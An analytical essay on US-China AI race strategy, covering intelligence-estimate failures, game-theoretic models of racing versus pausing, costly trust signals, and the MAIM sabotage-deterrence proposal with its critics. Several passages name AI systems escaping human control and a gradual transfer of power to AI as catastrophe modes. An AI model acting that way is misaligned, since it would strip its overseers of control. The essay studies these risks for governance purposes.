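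Western agencies had warnings. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some respected American scientists found plausible. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention, but did not know the size of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. He supplied information that years of satellite images had not, because a weapons plant and a vaccine plant can look alike from above.

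The error allowed the programme to grow for well over a decade with little outside pressure. Soviet officials had also misjudged the United States, which had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in 1991. The belief had helped him justify his own work.

A large AI programme would be harder to hide than a laboratory growing bacteria. The two are more alike once a site is known, because a data centre can change its work as invisibly as a vaccine plant could switch to making anthrax.

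### The surprise at DeepSeek's R1

Before January 2025, many American officials and developers believed that Chinese AI was well behind and that export controls would keep it there. DeepSeek then released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. OpenAI had introduced this approach a few months earlier with o1. According to Clark in *Import AI 398*, R1 scored 79.8 on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 for o1, and 65.9 on a coding test, compared with 67.2 for o1.

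A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers, reported that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they had been surprised. It inferred that the intelligence agencies had given no warning.

DeepSeek had hidden very little. It had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published a detailed report in December on the model R1 was built from. Analysts could have raised their estimates by reading what the company put online. They may have given this material little attention because they judged Chinese progress mainly by chips, which AI Frontiers considers a poor guide when progress comes from better algorithms.

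The reaction then went too far in the other direction. DeepSeek's December report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Many people took this for the full cost of developing the model, though the company had excluded earlier research and experiments. Clark wrote soon afterwards that the response was a bit overhyped, because computing power still mattered and American laboratories had much more of it.

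Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people in Washington still suspect that China has a hidden advantage. She argues that they fear losing the race so much that they overreact to selective evidence. The people she met there could not tell her how large a lead would be enough. If no result could reassure them, they are no longer using the evidence to test their beliefs about China's capabilities.

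These cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they can't show how often intelligence agencies make such errors. They also don't support a simple correction. Always lowering alarming estimates would have reduced the error on the missile gap but increased it on Soviet biological weapons. The good estimates usually relied on direct evidence of what the rival was doing, such as photographs of launchers or testimony from a defector, rather than guesses about what it could do.

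### The bodies that make the estimates

The National Intelligence Council prepares an annual public threat assessment on behalf of the U.S. intelligence agencies. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and expects it to try to displace the United States as the leader by 2030. The agencies had reported the same goal a year earlier, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

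The assessment's section on AI, about a page long, gives no estimate of China's lag and no probability for any Chinese breakthrough. It also does not discuss AI that automates AI research. The council offers policymakers more information in classified form, so the agencies may have estimates that the public cannot see. Nobody could tell from the public evidence whether the agencies' estimates have improved since the surprise at R1.

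Congress has ordered a more direct assessment of whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee, chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must make this assessment among other duties and meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

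The law does not define AGI, although Lawfare notes that an earlier version defined it as AI that could match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks. Without a definition, the committee could report either that China is pursuing AGI or that it is not, and be right in both cases. The section does not mention recursive improvement.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Pentagon to fill that gap in a March 2026 letter (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He asked whether China's leaders want AI that rapidly improves itself, how the United States would detect that they were close to it, and how well the Pentagon can predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release. Analysts could test their predictions by writing down a forecast before each release and comparing it with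 the results. Within a year, they would learn whether their estimates tended to be too high or too low.

The intelligence provisions of the same act, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), order a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal kind of joint judgement, on China's progress in biotechnology. They do not order one on Chinese AI, though they ban DeepSeek from the agencies' systems. They also require five agencies, not including the CIA, to survey their analysts every year for two years about bias and political pressure.

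Other proposals would add to this work. An amendment put before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have the Pentagon set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The Senate's intelligence bill would require the director of national intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export licence at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it.

China's Ministry of State Security and military intelligence service presumably make similar estimates of the United States, but the Chinese government publishes no counterpart to the American threat assessment. One of the closest public documents is an index of national AI innovation from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which the science ministry runs. The index has ranked the United States first and China second, but it does not show how close Beijing thinks American laboratories are to automating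 their research.

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that the article may express only the journal's own view. The article still makes it likely that people close to the leadership have considered the idea. An American analyst would have to guess whether they have tried to estimate how close the United States is to one, and what they concluded.

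## Why does distrust push states to accelerate?

Even with accurate estimates of each other's programmes, Washington and Beijing would each have to choose between speeding up and holding back, and the better choice for each would depend on what the other did. The American political scientist Robert Jervis examined the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A state that arms only to defend itself may frighten its neighbour into arming too, leaving both poorer and no safer.

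Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With frontier AI, the preparations are hard to tell apart, because the same data centre can do safety research one week and train a more capable system the next. People disagree about whether frontier AI favours attack. Some expect the leader to be able to overwhelm any rival, while others think a country slightly behind could still protect itself.

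### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Two simple games describe the choice between racing and holding back, and they have different remedies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to represent the view it opposes, that a powerful country should race to build AGI. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not help here, because a country that was certain its rival would pause would still race to get 4 instead of 3.

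If both countries prefer a joint pause to racing alone, they are in an assurance game:

| One country's payoff | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: pause | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game: pause | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 2 |

In an assurance game, each country does best by doing what the other does, so a joint pause and a joint race are both stable once both countries expect them. In Gan's model of a monitored pause, mutual racing likewise remains a possible outcome even when both countries would gain from an agreement.

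Countries may race in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, so an observer cannot tell from the race alone which one they are in. A pause in a prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, while in an assurance game it may be enough for each side to become confident that the other will pause too.

Whether a government would rather race alone than join a pause depends largely on how dangerous it thinks racing alone would be. Suppose it values winning safely at 10, a joint pause at 4 and losing control of its AI at 0. If it puts the chance of losing control at 25%, racing alone is worth 7.5, more than a joint pause, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 75%, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than a joint pause, and it is in an assurance game. Gan uses these two probabilities as the low and high cases for unrestrained development. The two governments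 could disagree about the danger, in which case the one that saw a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rival sincerely wanted to pause.

### How much trust does a pause need?

In the assurance game above, let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

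The same threshold is L / (L + G), where L is what a country loses by pausing when its rival races (here 2 − 0 = 2) and G is what it gains by pausing instead of racing when its rival pauses (here 4 − 3 = 1).

A higher estimate of the rival's intelligence-explosion potential can change these numbers in ways that make racing more or less attractive. If the rival could gain lasting dominance by racing alone, pausing alone might be worth −2. But if both countries are close to an intelligence explosion, a joint race may leave neither time for safety work, and its value may fall from 2 to 0.

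| What the government believes | Both race | Pause alone | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| A rival racing alone would dominate | 2 | −2 | 80% |
| A joint race would be catastrophic | 0 | 0 | none |
| Both of these beliefs | 0 | −2 | 67% |

The same intelligence report could therefore lead one official to favor racing and another to favor pausing. In the third row, a country loses nothing by pausing alone, so it can pause no matter how little it trusts its rival. When the government holds both beliefs, their effects cancel out and it needs as much trust as it did at the start.

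Fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which a failure harms every competitor. Economists would usually expect competitors to wait when a mistake would be very harmful, but in this model they race however large the catastrophe is. The table suggests why this can happen. If the rival's AI would destroy both countries anyway, holding back gives no protection, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice.

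Fear of a shared catastrophe lowers the threshold only if pausing alone would make the catastrophe less likely. It might, because a rival with nobody to beat could be more careful and would have fewer new ideas to copy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

A country also has to consider how much its rival trusts it. Suppose American officials are 90% sure that China's leaders prefer a joint pause to racing alone, but see only a 70% chance that such leaders would trust the United States enough to pause. They would then put the chance of a Chinese pause at 63%, just below the two-thirds threshold. Two governments that both want a pause can end up racing because each doubts that the other trusts it.

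### What rivals do when they learn where they stand

Better information about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

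A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
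|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak. The winner is then dangerous only when both teams are weak, which is rare if μ is high. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, and two strong teams can be as close as two weak ones. This is why making capabilities public doubles or nearly doubles the danger when μ is 3.

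The order reverses when both μ and enmity are low. A team that cares little about losing stops competing once it sees a modest gap, so the leader can be careful. With enmity of 0.5, a visible lead of 0.5 is enough for the leader to choose complete safety.

Ignorance is the safest condition in every case in the table, but governments can hardly aim for it because they would also have to know nothing about their own programmes. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories that measure how much of their research AI already does are largely no longer ignorant in this way.

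Their model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their two-state model, a lead makes victory more likely but does not guarantee it. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness, m. Giving up a tenth of full safety raises a state's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 65% at m = 6, and to about 88% at m = 20.

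More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the paper's main example, which assumes high enmity, public information makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When states learn each other's positions, those far apart compete less, but those close together cut safety to get ahead. In a less decisive race, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the reduction in competition outweighs the added risk.

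Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In the missile race of the 1950s, one state armed heavily because it wrongly believed it was far behind. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret and built six weapons without setting off a race with its rivals. When the Soviet Union publicly showed its progress by launching Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later. Argentina and Brazil knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and did not try to race them. The cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and they differ in many ways besides information. For example, the satellite race carried little risk of a shared disaster.

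According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technologies, a follower will not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. China is a capable follower, so how reassuring this result is depends mainly on how hostile China and the US are to each other.

An approaching intelligence explosion would make the AI race look more decisive, because a lead of a few months could grow into a large gap in capability. Publishing the two countries' positions might therefore calm the race while an explosion seems distant but make it more dangerous once one seems near. The effect would also depend on the measure used, since Chinese developers look close behind in released models but far behind in compute. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can lead states to cut back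 on safety for an advantage that does not exist.

In both models, states are already racing and choose only how careful to be; they cannot pause or make an agreement. The results are a reason to think before publishing a close comparison, but weak evidence against inspections. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder building trust.

### Signals that build trust

Governments can try to raise each other's trust above the threshold with costly signals, which are actions that a state would be reluctant to take if it meant to exploit its rival. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that two trustworthy states can reassure each other with these signals if trustworthy states are willing to run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

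Kydd applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for equal cuts in return. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have been much less likely to give up those troops.

Bayes' rule shows how such a signal could work for AI. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China would keep to a joint pause. China then takes a costly step, such as halting a large training run for several months under observation. The officials think a trustworthy government would do this 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 15% of the time, so their estimate rises to 80%. If China had the chance and did nothing, their estimate would fall to 32%. A speech in favour of cooperation would leave it at 50% if both kinds of government were equally likely to give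 one.

*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* describes laboratory experiments that tested Kydd's model. The signals changed behaviour in the direction he predicted. This supports the mechanism, though people in a laboratory risk far less than governments do.

It is hard to find a step that is risky enough to convince a rival but not ruinous if the rival fails to respond. Opening one data centre to inspectors proves little if a country could do its secret research elsewhere. Slowing down unilaterally is more convincing but can backfire. In Gan's main scenario, some domestic rules reduce the leader's own chance of a catastrophe but raise the world's, because the follower keeps racing and can catch up when both countries have very capable AI.

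### The case for an American lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. He expects automated scientists to compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. In his view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. If an intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months might suffice.

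Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could prevent this. The United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons each after the arms control of the 1980s, so a country that cheated could not gain much. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheats could win everything. He would instead have the United States build a lead of about two years and use part of that time to work on safety. Once China could see that it would lose, Washington would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

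President Trump and Amodei both rejected a full stop in 2026, Amodei partly for this reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the official American AI plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

One reply is that an American national project would have to succeed at too many things. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, lists seven challenges. The project would have to keep its lead, overcome possible limits of hardware and software, turn the lead into a decisive advantage, and keep control of its AI. It would also have to avoid war, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and prevent anyone from seizing power at home. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, all seven would succeed only about 48% of the time. The team favours an international halt, which it admits would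 be difficult to implement.

Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government that is willing to give up perhaps six months for safety during an intelligence explosion, even though it believes every month matters. A country two years ahead might do that. The United States does not appear to have such a lead, at least in released models, and trying to build one could make China speed up.

### The case against racing

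Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AGI may be near and could give the country that controls it power over all others, but they still think racing is against that country's interests. They discuss five possible catastrophes: AI escaping human control, deliberate misuse of AI, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of shocks that societies cannot absorb, and a gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. Success at alignment, which means getting AI to act as its developers intend, would not by itself prevent the last four.

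Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect racing to weaken safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if a developer won't stop after a bad result for fear of falling behind. Advocates of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to work with, so a slowdown would delay them too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many remedies are political. Passing laws and negotiating with China take time, and better AI may not speed them up much.

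Leading in AI may be less of an advantage than it seems. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate a rival, and the rival could prevent that by stealing the leading models or sabotaging the data centres. An intelligence explosion could open a large gap quickly, but it would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious danger and proposes making the laboratories much more secure.

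Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma to reflect these arguments. They lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for a joint pause. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is as good as pausing if the rival pauses, and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). A government would still have a reason to race unless it were certain that its rival would pause.

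Their case therefore needs further support. They expect cooperation to bring extra benefits, including joint work on safety and on preventing misuse. If these benefits raised the value of a joint pause from 3 to 4, the countries would be in an assurance game with a threshold of 50%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs also omit the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If that made a joint race worse than pausing alone, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

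They do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They think nobody can be certain of this, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. In July 2025, they did not believe a race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their models. This evidence is now dated, because American laboratories have since automated much more of their research. But many Chinese developers still publish their models, and there is still no public evidence that Beijing has decided to race.

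### Why good intelligence does not end a race

Suppose American intelligence agencies could read every document in Beijing and correctly concluded that China's leaders intended to keep a pause. Washington might still be afraid to pause, because those leaders could change their minds or be replaced. Unlike the players in a simple game, states change their leaders and values. China has the same problem with the United States, where a new president takes office in January 2029.

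Even a small monthly risk that China will abandon the pause adds up. If Washington is certain of China's intentions today but that risk is 2% a month, the probability that China is still pausing falls below 80% after about 11 months and below two-thirds after about 20. The probability is about 30% after five years, the length of the pause that the AI Futures Project proposes.

Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Each country may be sincere, but neither can bind its future leaders. Gan cites Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), who showed that rivals can come into conflict even when both are well informed and neither has misjudged the other, because an advantage won today also brings gains later. In AI, a secret advance might not benefit a country until months later, when its better systems had sped up its research.

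The problem also affects promises about how a country would use superintelligence. American leaders could sincerely promise not to dominate China after winning a race. But if superintelligence gave them the power that Aschenbrenner expects, China could not enforce the promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive war especially plausible when a country cannot credibly make such a promise.

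An accurate estimate can even make this fear worse by showing how soon the danger will arrive. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a study by Bas and Coe (2016) of nuclear weapons programmes, which found that the estimated time until a rival finished its weapon predicted preventive war better than the existence of the programme did. A government that learned its rival was six months from an intelligence explosion might feel it had to act at once, even without evidence of hostile plans.

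Up-to-date intelligence helps with the commitment problem if it leaves enough time to respond. If Washington could detect a Chinese breakout and restart its own development before the advance became decisive, it would not have to predict what China's leaders would want years later.

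## Could the threat of sabotage take the place of trust?

A government that cannot trust its rival to stop could threaten to stop it by force. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a strategy based on such threats, proposed in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If a state sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, and the prospect of sabotage would deter states from trying. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat would penalize racing without requiring an agreement.

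The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state instead acts before its rival has superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want the arrangement to hold for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint.

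### What the scheme assumes

MAIM rests on four premises:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others.
2. Its rivals would not believe its promises of restraint, and would also fear that it might lose control of its AI.
3. They would watch its programme closely enough to see the bid coming.
4. They could disrupt the project, and would risk retaliation to do so.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the premise that the winner of an AI race could dominate the loser, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He doubts that AGI could give a state high confidence of destroying a well-organised nuclear force in one strike. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers and find other ways to deliver bombs, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike under real conditions.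 If Fearon is right, the loser could still protect itself from invasion and would have much less reason to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the size of the gap matters, not who is first. If China's AI stayed nearly as good as America's, an American lead of a week would not leave China powerless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

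Leaders might act on a belief in domination even if it were false. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in the same volume that leaders' expectations matter more for stability than the true pace of AI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from related RAND research that teaching policymakers to take powerful AI seriously could make a preventive attack more likely.

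Critics also doubt that states could carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, laboratories have weak security and the supply of chips is fragile. In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr answers that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The two claims concern different tasks. Delaying one developer's largest project would require much less than crippling a national industry, but it would achieve less because other developers could continue.

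A state might also use the threat of sabotage to get ahead. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expects that China could threaten American projects while racing to develop AI itself. In Gan's main scenario, where the follower needs a year to catch up with a stopped leader, sabotage that delayed the leader by six months would shrink the lead considerably, though it would not put the follower in front. The leader would have good reason to see the sabotage as part of a bid for dominance.

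To keep the scheme stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states agree on a ladder of responses, so that they could begin with limited disruption and give the rival a chance to stop. States should also discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer civilians. They should not protect their projects so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance. Stronger versions of MAIM add inspections and other verification.

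### Deciding that a rival has crossed the line

A government that relies on MAIM has to trust its own analysts instead of its rival's promises. The clearest red line that Hendrycks and Khoja offer is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems engineer the next generation. This would be AL5 on the scale that Anthropic uses. None of the company's research had reached that level in August 2026, which outsiders know only because Anthropic published it.

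Even a government that could tell when a rival had fully automated its AI research might misjudge the danger. Progress at a fully automated laboratory would gradually slow if its returns to research were below 1, while a partly automated one could already be advancing quickly. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that full automation could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line.

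They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But people would notice at once if the grid failed, whereas a laboratory that removed the last people from its research might look no different from outside.

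A government that suspects a breakout can be wrong whether it attacks or waits:

| | The rival is close to a decisive advance | The rival is not close |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | The attack may prevent domination, but the rival may retaliate | False alarm: an unnecessary attack, with the same risk of retaliation |
| **Wait** | Missed alarm: the rival may dominate, or lose control of its AI | Peace holds, and analysts can gather more evidence |

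How sure a government should be before attacking depends on the harm it expects from attacking and from failing to stop a real threat. Suppose failing to stop a real threat would do it 100 units of harm, and an attack would do it 20, including the expected retaliation. If attacks always work, the government should attack once the probability of a real threat exceeds 20%. In the earlier example of a covert programme, one signal raised that probability from 10% to 40%, so the government would attack despite a 60% chance that no programme existed. If attacks worked only half the time, the threshold would be 40%. If an attack did 60 units of harm and worked half the time, no evidence could justify it, and a rival who knew this would have little reason to fear sabotage.

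Waiting for better evidence is often the best choice. If there is a 40% chance that the programme exists, an immediate attack has an expected loss of 20. Suppose another month would settle whether it exists, and the government would attack only if it did. Waiting then has a lower expected loss unless a real programme has more than a 37.5% chance of becoming unstoppable within the month. A government that fears a very fast intelligence explosion can therefore decide to attack when the same evidence would otherwise lead it to keep spying.

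### Could governments see enough?

In a critique published in August 2025 by AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as measures of progress. Analysts would also have to follow new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, as well as talent and energy. Satellite images and sales records help much less with these.

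Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency understands them. Both governments would know this, and each could fear that the other will attack out of alarm. If Washington believes that Beijing thinks an American breakthrough is near, it may expect an attack and strike first. Beijing can reason the same way, so conflict could break out even if neither country was close to superintelligence.

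Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some of them spread over several sites. He thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, though outsiders can study the models they release openly. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs fewer resources and less centralisation. Arnold objects that the tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

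His last objection is that spying can provoke the rival and can also be a form of theft. A foreign agency judging how close Anthropic was to an intelligence explosion would want the details of Anthropic's speed-up that the company keeps from competitors. If Anthropic caught the spy, it could not tell whether his government meant to monitor its progress or copy it, and it would tighten its security either way.

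Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, and governments may prepare to sabotage each other whatever anyone recommends. But this reply defends the parts of MAIM that improve communication better than it defends the threat itself. A state that has prepared an attack and announced what would trigger it can act on a mistaken report faster than one that has not.

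Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had raised a related worry, that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. Gradual progress would make a sudden loss less likely, but it would leave governments without a clear red line to defend.

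### When doubt leads to war

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in military build-ups. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in military power and a rival that can attack before the investment pays off. When the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. When the investment can escape detection, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the build-up only once it is complete. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

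A simple calculation shows why both things happen. Suppose a state gains 10 from an AI bid that escapes sabotage, and loses 10 if its rival attacks, whether or not the state was making a bid. The rival attacks whenever it sees a warning signal. Except in the case of perfect observation, the chances of a signal below come from the earlier examples of evidence, concealment and bluff.

| What the rival can observe | Chance of attack on a bidder | Chance of attack on a state holding back | Average result of bidding | Average result of holding back |
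|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 0% | −10 | 0 |
| A fairly good signal | 60% | 10% | −2 | −1 |
| A signal weakened by secrecy | 20% | 10% | +6 | −1 |
| A signal with many false alarms | 60% | 40% | −2 | −4 |

Holding back is the better choice in the top two rows, and bidding is better in the others. Secrecy undermines deterrence because bidders often escape attack. False alarms undermine it because a state that holds back may be attacked anyway. Making the threat more frightening does not fix that, because it frightens states that hold back as well as those that bid.

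Poor observation can also lead a government to attack after finding nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its suspicion is right, and would attack at anything above 20%. If it looks for a fairly good signal and finds nothing, its estimate falls to 16%, and it waits. If secrecy has weakened the signal, finding nothing lowers the estimate only to 28%, and it attacks. Unclear evidence leads to war when the government is already suspicious, expects an attack to work at little loss to itself, and cannot expect better evidence in time.

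*Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a more optimistic formal model, in which states have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. War remains possible, but it is less common than in models where states know these shifts in advance. The result may not apply to an intelligence explosion. A state that judges the future by the past would be slow to detect one, so it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real explosions.

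MAIM tries to give the AI race the kind of penalty that deters a nuclear first strike. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a first strike has a fixed cost I and a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D. The strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 1, success must be worth more than 102 when π is 50%, and more than 910 when π is 10%. The prospect of retaliation therefore makes waiting safe. The paper's AGI race has no threat of retaliation, so fear of disaster does not restrain anyone. Under MAIM, states would impose a penalty by sabotaging AI projects before anyone wins.

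Mazarr considers this the reverse of what kept the nuclear peace, which depended on each side knowing that a first strike would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, because the developer still loses its project. But uncertainty about the culprit could also lead a government to mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage, or to retaliate against the wrong country.

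### Slower programmes or more secret ones?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to slow an ambitious programme even if its government refuses to stop, because the government would divert money and engineers to protecting it. They also think that a state which hardened its laboratories and refused to talk would reveal its hostile intentions. The second claim is doubtful, since a state that only feared sabotage would do much the same. If a hostile state would harden its laboratories 90% of the time and a defensive one 80%, an observer who thought a state 50% likely to be hostile would raise that estimate to only 53% after seeing it harden its laboratories.

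RAND researchers recommend such protection to the United States. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive the transition to AGI, whoever leads. Mazarr recommends dispersing and concealing parts of the industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, both countries would be safer from attack, but each would know less about the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if a rival's project could resist covert sabotage and only an open missile attack could stop it, a state would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

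The threat of sabotage also gives a state reasons to hurry. RAND's critics of MAIM note that a state that halts development ends up about as badly off as one that loses its programme to sabotage, so it may as well try to finish. If superintelligence would protect its owner from attack, finishing sooner would also shorten the period in which the state is exposed. A state whose project needs many visible data centres might still slow down, because it could neither hide the project nor finish it quickly. The threat would be less effective against software research spread over smaller sites, which could itself lead to an intelligence explosion.

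The threat of sabotage would put more pressure on the United States than on China. More is publicly known about American data centres than about Chinese ones, and American developers appear closer to automating their research, so China would have clearer targets. But China may not want to carry out its threat, because sabotage would destroy advances it might otherwise use. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let American companies lead, then copy their advances and apply them better.

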